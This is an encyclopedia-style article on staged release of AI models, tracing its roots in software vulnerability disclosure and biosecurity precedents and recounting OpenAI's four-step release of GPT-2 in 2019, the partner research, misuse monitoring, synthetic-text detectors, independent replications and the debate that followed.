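# Staged release of AI models and its roots in disclosure norms

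## Disclosure norms in computer security and biology before 2019

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, with time between them to study its effects. The AI laboratory OpenAI introduced the term with its language model GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) defines it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The idea has roots in computer security and biology, where researchers had argued for decades about findings that might be too dangerous to publish immediately.

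A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large quantity of writing with some words hidden, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the hidden words well. These parameters, also called weights, are numbers, sometimes billions of them, that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. To write an article, the trained model repeatedly predicts the next word and adds it to the text. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and change what it does by training it further on text of their choosing (fine-tuning). The developer cannot recall copies of the weights once other people have them.

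Researchers nonetheless expected one another to share such files freely. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, traces the custom to ordinary scientific reasons. Code serves the same purpose as a biologist's lab notebook, since it lets others repeat the experiment, and the model itself lets them check that it performs as the paper reports. Retraining a large model from the code can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so authors post the weights too, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. They get citations in return but have no say in what other people do with the work. Shevlane found that the arrangement gave no specific role to risks to society.

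### How security researchers disclose flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private files or take over a machine. Knowing about it helps both attackers and the people who repair the software, so it matters who learns of it first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US-funded body, has passed vulnerability reports between finders and software makers since 1988. Its *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the finder's problem to two recurring questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?"

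Under responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maker, directly or through a coordinator. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch, and warns other firms that build on the same code. Users then install the patch. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, pointed out that the flaw remains open on users' devices until they do. Finally, the finder or coordinator publishes the technical details on an agreed date or when a deadline runs out.

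Advocates of full disclosure would skip the private stage and publish flaws to everyone immediately. They argue that makers have little incentive to fix a flaw nobody else knows about, because it does them little harm and fixing it costs money. Google's researchers let makers choose the date of publication for over a decade, according to Project Zero (2019); many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Secrecy also protects users only until attackers find the same flaw, which happens often enough to matter. Publication lets the people who run computer systems decide which patches are urgent, or protect a system by other means while they wait.

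The argument for delay is that publishing a flaw before a fix exists lets people exploit it who could not have found it themselves. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* cites public safety in rejecting immediate publication when no attack has been seen. It also rejects indefinite silence, because finders who see no orderly way to publish often go public anyway to force the maker to act.

The compromise was to publish flaws after a deadline. On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that it would soon start publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed, with room for exceptions. It continued to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to attack a flaw, as Government Technology reported at the time. Project Zero later settled on a 90-day deadline. By July 2025, it had applied that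 deadline to 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time.

Project Zero published details of the other 95 flaws with no patch available, and argued that this did little harm. It reasoned that a typical report covers only one of the chain of flaws that an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. That reasoning depends on attacks being hard to build, and AI has made them easier. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November 2026 that Project Zero would shorten its deadlines because language models had sped up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. Attackers can also now use a patch to identify the flaw it repairs almost immediately, so Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait between a fix and publishing details.

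Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Anthropic, an AI company whose models find flaws in other people's software, reasoned that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The table compares Anthropic's terms with those of CERT/CC and Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| Body | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced changes | If attackers already use the flaw |
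|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Possibly sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

Project Zero is making the cut in steps because software makers warned that a sudden one would expose flaws before they could fix them. The worry is reasonable. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list for 2026 includes a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in eight days and a graphics chip flaw that took its maker, Imagination, 101 days. On 3 November, six flaws were past their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

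### Precautions in biology and medicine

Disclosure deadlines work in software because a patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users by automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that, for these reasons, publishing a flaw after the software's maker has had time to respond will often help defenders more than attackers. They contrast this with research on how to make a pathogen, where publication may help defenders much less because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote). Biologists have applied most of their precautions before publication, to the experiment itself.

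The best-known precedent is the Asilomar meeting. In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work might resume. They agreed that most of it could go ahead under containment matched to its estimated danger, but that some experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the same approach in 1976. The restrictions applied to laboratory work, and scientists remained free to publish their findings.

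Biosafety levels match laboratory precautions to the danger of the work. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) surveyed them as a possible model for AI. Staff work at an open bench at level 1, while level 4, the level for Ebola, requires special clothing, an airlock and separate waste disposal. Bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define the levels, a safety officer inside the laboratory enforces the rules, and outside auditors may make unannounced visits.

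Institutional review boards protect the human subjects of medical and behavioural research. A board judges each proposal before the study starts. It exempts studies with minimal risk, gives slightly riskier ones a quick review and the rest a full one, and can suspend a study it has already approved. Boards focus on the people in the study, and much less on what others might later do with the results. Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that, for all these borrowed norms, having a norm on paper does not show that researchers follow it widely or that it does more good than harm.

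Releasing genomic data is closer to releasing a model, because both involve controlling access to a file. NIH keeps genetic and health records from many studies in a database called dbGaP. Anyone can read the study descriptions, but a scientist who wants individual participants' records must apply, state a purpose and accept conditions on use. A committee then decides whether to grant access. In 2008, a team led by Nils Homer showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could sometimes tell from pooled statistics whether that person had taken part in a study. In response, NIH moved the pooled statistics behind the application process. Ten years later, it reassessed the risk and reopened most of them.

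### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, biologists faced the question of whether to publish potentially dangerous research. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had studied whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both teams produced altered viruses that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. NIH had funded the work to help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. The work was also clearly dual-use research, meaning that it could be used for harm as well as benefit.

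The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the government did not order the journals to comply. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to share the missing details with scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 the leading researchers in the field announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which in the end lasted a year.

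Nobody managed to set up the channel for sharing the missing details. Doing so would have meant deciding which foreign scientists qualified, keeping the material from leaking, and complying with export and freedom-of-information law. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February concluded that this could not happen quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

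The board met again at the end of March and reversed its decision. It had heard new evidence in closed session and received revised manuscripts with clearer explanations of the risks and the public health value. It judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in full in June.

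The board had asked for an arrangement like dbGaP's, with a public summary and the sensitive part reserved for vetted readers. NIH had built dbGaP's application process before the data went in. For the flu papers, the government was still trying to create such a process while two journals waited, and the plan failed largely because none was ready.

Since then US policy has concentrated on which experiments the government will pay for. The government issued rules for overseeing dual-use research in March 2012. From October 2014 to December 2017 it paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, meaning work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A broader policy, written in 2024, was about to take effect when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025. The order required agencies to suspend federally funded work that it classed as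 dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write one, a deadline the office missed.

### The first proposals for AI

The researchers who first asked whether AI needed its own publication rules had the bird flu dispute in mind. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a 2017 workshop and had contributors from OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organizations. It noted that AI researchers shared nearly everything by default, and asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay or withhold a finding. Its main precedent was the handling of software flaws, but it also cited the biologists' debate over gain-of-function research as a model for discussing such questions.

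"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended no single rule and listed options to explore. One was a risk assessment before publication, in which researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available and then decide how much to publish. They could release anything from a rough description to a trained model with code and tutorials. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result. This also slows down honest researchers.

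A second option, "central access licensing", would let people use a capability over the internet while the provider kept the code. The provider could limit the speed of use and forbid abuse in the terms of service. The drawbacks were already clear: users might reconstruct the model from its answers, well-meaning researchers would be unable to see how it worked, and power would become concentrated in the few organisations that ran the service. Some people at the workshop considered that concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

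A third proposal was to share hazardous results only with organisations that met set standards, such as good security or openness to inspection, and to publish more widely if their analysis found no harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also raises the question of whether every AI development should go through a stage of limited sharing, which is close to staged release.

Its contributors were wary of their own suggestions. They thought limits on the spread of code would never fully work, because well-resourced attackers could steal it. They warned companies against using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and wanted anyone who borrowed a practice such as responsible disclosure to give public reasons for it. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for flaws in AI systems, a question that returned in the dispute over GPT-2.

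OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), its own summary of the work, lists risk assessment before publication and selective sharing among the possible remedies. Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it meant to follow. It was then publishing most of its research, but it wrote in the Charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In February 2019 OpenAI quoted that forecast to explain why it was holding back the full GPT-2.

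## OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in four steps, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on text from eight million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up. GPT-2 could continue a few lines of writing in the same style for a page or more. When OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story that included a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

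In OpenAI's tests, GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, but could do poorly on technical ones. Some passages were repetitive or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The model could also answer questions about a text, summarise and translate without being trained specifically for those tasks. On the Winograd Schema test, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score over 92%.

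OpenAI named four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them easy to do on a large scale and that fine-tuning would give more control over the output. OpenAI had itself fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to write reviews that matched a chosen star rating and product category.

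OpenAI published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

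### The decision inside OpenAI

The doubts began in 2018, while staff were trying out early versions. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered asking people whether to worry about "deep fakes for text" and finding them mostly confused. Some urged the lab not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. The model kept improving as training continued. Colleagues became much more alarmed around the turn of the year, when Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and Theresa May, then the British prime minister, and sent them samples, noting which had come out on the first try.

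Danger was only part of the reason for withholding the model, and Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". AI was advancing quickly, and Cameron thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low, they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would matter much more. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

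Competition affected the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and named generating realistic long articles as one of its exciting uses. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

### What OpenAI called it, and when

The phrase most often attached to GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", comes from headlines and does not appear in OpenAI's February post. Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019) ran in *The Independent* the day after the announcement. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* traced the confusion to an email OpenAI had sent selected journalists before the announcement, half of it about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI said afterwards that it had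 not known the model was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called the headline "overwrought". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) still quotes the phrase as OpenAI's own. The headlines exaggerated OpenAI's certainty, but OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse.

In February, OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. It gave no schedule in the post for releasing larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. This initially looked to Shevlane like a partial release. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it announced the second model in an update below the original post.

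| Date in 2019 | Parameters | First reported as | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Research paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models; part of the training data; a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Template for sharing agreements; first version of OpenAI's report |
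| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the fullest account of the nine months, describes staged release as the process that OpenAI chose in February. OpenAI likewise referred in its November post to "our original staged release plan". The February text does not support this, and MIT Technology Review had reported in August that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May. Staff may have had further releases in mind from the start, but they did not announce them. Miles Brundage, who worked on both the May update and the report, defended the process after leaving OpenAI, writing that the lab had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety*, 2025). That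 is accurate for the months from May onwards, but in the first three months outsiders had no published plan against which to judge OpenAI's conduct.

In May OpenAI also listed what it had considered before releasing the 355-million-parameter model, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would build an equivalent, how much demand there was for good uses, and what signs of misuse had appeared. OpenAI judged the risk substantially lower than the full model's and thought many groups could already train something comparable. It did not say how much weight it gave each factor.

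### Sharing the withheld models with partners

The May update paired staged release with partnership-based sharing, which means giving an unreleased model to chosen research groups under a legal agreement. This met an obvious difficulty with releasing models in order of size. Experience with a small model may not reveal what a larger one can do, so somebody outside the lab has to study the larger one before its release. By August OpenAI had four partners:

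- Cornell University studied how easily false news written by a model takes people in.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

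Some partners received the model itself, while others could only generate text from it through a secure interface. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the agreement, a partner could use the model only for the research purposes written into its own contract. It could not pass the model on, use it commercially or publish anything derived from it without permission. It had to update OpenAI on its work every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The agreement narrowly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited.

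These terms resemble those of dbGaP, the US genetic database, but dbGaP has a standing process for all applicants, whereas OpenAI negotiated each agreement separately and at length. The terms also gave OpenAI power over research on its own product, since a partner who found something alarming in GPT-2 needed OpenAI's approval to publish it. Four groups could also do only a limited amount of research. In April a colleague had warned Cameron that the lab was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions, Cameron told Shevlane.

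### How convincing the text was

Research at Cornell bore most directly on the release decisions. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first tested articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In one group of readers, 72% judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

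Kreps and McCain then stopped selecting stories by hand, to imitate propaganda produced in bulk. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read one story. They rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4, and Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

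The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The smallest model scored significantly lower than the other two. The gap between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Several suspected "fake news", but none indicated that a machine might have written it.

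The survey was limited because all the stories began from one sentence about one event, and the write-up gives no score for a real article for comparison. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A propagandist who generates many stories and posts only the best would gain more from the full model than the average scores suggest.

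Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four extremist ideologies to see whether extremists could adapt it to their own purposes. The resulting text kept largely to the themes and vocabulary of each ideology, which showed that the model could produce such propaganda. The researchers did not examine whether readers would find it persuasive or whether any extremist group intended to use the model this way.

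OpenAI itself tested for biased output, another concern it had stated in February. Its staff gave the two largest models short prompts and sorted at least 100 responses to each. Both models tended to describe criminals as men and to associate God with Christianity. The full model showed no significant increase in gender, racial or religious bias over the smaller one, so these tests gave OpenAI no new reason to withhold it.

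### Watching for misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse of the released models by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sort possible offenders into three tiers. The bottom tier consists of people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or merely curious. The middle tier consists of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consists of highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states.

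People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, and OpenAI believed the main reason was the press coverage in February. The discussion had died down by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no clear cases of anyone sharing malicious code. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing software to do so.

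This is reasonable evidence about the lower two tiers, but almost none about the top one. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and that such groups are notoriously hard to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with the model, but they argued that staged release would mainly affect less skilled people anyway. That is partly convincing, since a well-funded group could train its own model, though a free download would still save it that work.

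Another weakness was that the monitoring covered only models already released. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, and each larger model improved on both. Quiet forums in October were therefore weak evidence of what people would do with the full model. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that Clark later compared the decision to a financial trade, in which one can be right about what is coming but badly wrong about when.

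### Detecting synthetic text

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, releasing the model would be less risky. Detection software looks for statistical differences between human and generated writing. OpenAI's simple detector, published in May, relied on how often single words and pairs of words occurred. In a test where half the passages were human and half were GPT-2's, so guessing would score 50%, its accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest.

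For the November release, OpenAI built a much stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, on human-written and GPT-2 text. It classified about 95% of passages correctly when the full GPT-2 had written half of them. Accuracy was lower for short passages and passed 90% only at roughly 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Accuracy also depended on the method used to choose each next word from GPT-2's list of likely ones. A detector trained on text produced with one method could do little better than chance on text produced with another.

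Even 95% accuracy is of limited use, because synthetic posts are normally a small minority. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are synthetic, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the synthetic posts, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human posts, wrongly accusing the people who wrote them. Only about one in six of the 590 flagged posts is synthetic. With error rates of 0.1%, the detector would catch nearly all the synthetic posts and flag about ten human ones. For this reason, OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

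A weaker detector can still help if it rarely flags human writing. Middlebury's researchers tested an existing detector on text from their fine-tuned models and found that it missed most of the generated text but almost never flagged human writing. They argued that if such a tool flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect a language model.

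### The decision to release the full model

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It wrote that it was more inclined to release the model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could also cite good uses of the smaller models, including tools for correcting grammar and completing computer code. Other groups had published comparable models by then, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that this had contributed to the decision. Publicly, however, OpenAI said it had continued with its plan, even though larger models were already available, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

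The argument from credibility holds for the final release, because once the 774-million model was public, releasing the full one could do only whatever harm it added. But judging each model only against the last makes it easy to keep releasing larger ones, because several small increases in harm can add up to a large one. The biggest jump in credibility that Kreps and McCain measured, 0.65 points, was between the models released in May and August. Their write-up is dated October, weeks after the August release.

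OpenAI never published a threshold for stopping the release, so nobody outside the company could tell what result would have kept the full model back. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plans, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse. Its only numerical standard was for detection, and the November detector fell well short of it. OpenAI conceded that a 95% detection rate was too low for a detector to work alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts. It published the detector to help researchers, knowing that this would also help people trying to evade it.

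Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations based on the release. The first was to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of publication, which OpenAI had found difficult to do in advance. They wanted people from outside AI to take part wherever a system would affect the wider public. OpenAI had already begun work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations.

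They also called for infrastructure that would let many groups share the work of studying risks. Labs could vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as happens with genomic data, instead of negotiating each agreement separately. However, each additional partner would make a leak or theft more likely, and private sharing could disadvantage researchers who have little computing power.

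The last recommendation was that AI labs talk to one another before they publish. Researchers normally keep results private until a paper appears, and OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got in reproducing GPT-2. Before February it had not known whether or when another lab would publish something similar, so it could not tell how much time withholding the model would gain.

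## The dispute over GPT-2 and over the security analogy

Many machine-learning researchers criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, while people working on AI policy largely welcomed the decision, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* noted that OpenAI was apparently the first major laboratory to cite safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. Some critics thought its real aim was publicity.

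### Publicity and exaggerated danger

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called the GPT-2 announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat* (2019). Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait.

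Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, made a more careful case on his blog *Approximately Correct*. He accepted that OpenAI's staff might be genuinely worried. He had considered fabricated text a risk since 2015, when he trained a model to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he saw no benefit in withholding GPT-2, because he considered it ordinary progress that any of dozens of equally strong labs might have made within a month or two. He also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage. When a reader replied that OpenAI had only wanted to buy time for discussion, Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was a poor way to start that discussion.

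In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman disputed the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. He cited its result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. The test is scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model makes confident and correct guesses. The previous best score was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2. Zelikman conceded that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power, but thought it valuable to know how much they could achieve.

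Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, agreed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the method was not new, but thought this objection missed the point. He had helped develop the techniques behind such models and had warned about their misuse, but few people outside the field took much notice until OpenAI showed what the models could do.

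Shevlane points out that a lab in OpenAI's position can hardly avoid being accused of hype. To justify withholding a model, it has to say that the model can do something new and powerful, which is also how researchers claim scientific credit. University researchers already resented the attention that company labs got for similar work. OpenAI briefed journalists in advance, which gave Lipton's suspicion some support, but a lab can seek publicity for a real risk. Lipton's forecast was also too short, since nobody published the weights of a comparable model for six months.

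### Open research and smaller laboratories

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, objected in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy would damage the field. Shared code lets researchers check results and immediately build on one another's work. Zhang feared that other labs would follow OpenAI's example and end this culture of sharing.

Zhang also argued that secrecy was the wrong protection against technology that deceives people, because such technology, unlike nuclear weapons, loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop made such editing easy for everyone, and people became more sceptical. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, but wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

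Zelikman replied that distrust of text would do much more harm than distrust of photographs, because people communicate mainly in words. Websites could verify that every user is human, but many users would lose their anonymity. People could instead read only writers they already trust, but that would reinforce echo chambers. Zelikman worried most about fake public support. Fake comments sent to the US telecoms regulator during its net neutrality debate had stood out because they used nearly identical wording, but a language model could word each one differently.

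Anandkumar also complained that poorer labs fall behind when rich ones stop sharing, because large models need expensive computing power and data. She said the decision put academics "at a big disadvantage" (The Lowdown Blog, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, 2019). She thought it would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups. Rebecca Crootof (2019), a legal scholar writing in Lawfare, answered that OpenAI had reduced this disadvantage by sharing the model with trusted partners. That helped only slightly, because there were four partners and everyone else had to wait for the public release.

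### Copies of GPT-2

Critics also called the delay futile because others could train the same model. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that training it for a month on 80 rented graphics processors would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A group willing to train for ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

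Howard concluded from this that the delay would probably give society at least a couple of months to prepare. He welcomed that, comparing a release without warning to a zero-day, an attack on a software flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. But he also concluded that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, while many of the small organisations that might help to counter it could not. He ended by admitting that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

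Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his model unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using OpenAI's published code and roughly $43,000 of free computing power from Google. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had attracted him to the project because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

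OpenAI's Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators called Leahy the next day and described the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. But he argued, as Shevlane's OpenAI source Cameron had argued inside the lab, that caution should become the norm before anyone built more dangerous systems. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm, and kept his model private. It turned out to be significantly worse than OpenAI's, but he wrote in *Addendum* (2019) that this did not affect his main argument.

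On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, posted the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. In tests of text prediction, it was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter model. They wanted to show that an attacker could easily replicate GPT-2, and that withholding it therefore kept it only from everyone else. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait could replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000.

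Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Gokaslan told Shevlane that copies of GPT-2 advertised Google's AI chips, which for a while were the easiest to train such a model on. Nvidia, whose chips compete with Google's, responded in August with Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Nvidia kept Megatron's weights private (to avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron) but published the training code, which Gokaslan thought a high-school student with enough money could use to build a GPT-2. In September the software company Salesforce released the weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the content of its text.

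### Why a delay depends on other laboratories

OpenAI could withhold GPT-2's weights, but the delay would last only until another group released an equivalent model. For the delay to last longer, every group able to build one had to wait too. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, because a group that breaks an agreement to wait gains an advantage over those that keep it.

Shevlane argues that AI research is badly suited to this kind of restraint. In 2020 one leading conference accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. More than half of the papers came only from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing. Researchers also build their careers on publications. Because each advance is small, most of what anyone needs to copy a model is already public.

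Companies found it easier to wait because they can review papers before publication and employ people who worry about the firm's reputation. Hugging Face, normally committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a larger version of its model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought the risk of fake news was overstated.

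Gokaslan and Cohen emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no answer, and neither they nor Salesforce consulted OpenAI's policy team before publishing. In March, the Partnership on AI had brought together researchers and managers for a dinner, but they could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them.

Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the copies had made OpenAI's secrecy pointless. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, estimating that it kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for four to seven months. The delay depended on the goodwill of people whom OpenAI had not asked in advance.

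### Whether releasing a generator helps defenders

In May 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced Grover, a model built to write fake news. A user supplied details such as a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote an article to match. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

Rowan Zellers, who led the work, told Shevlane that the greatest danger was keeping such models from researchers, because malicious groups would eventually build their own and nobody would have a defence. His team published the training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. It gave the largest generator to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked them up on Google, and released it to everyone in September.

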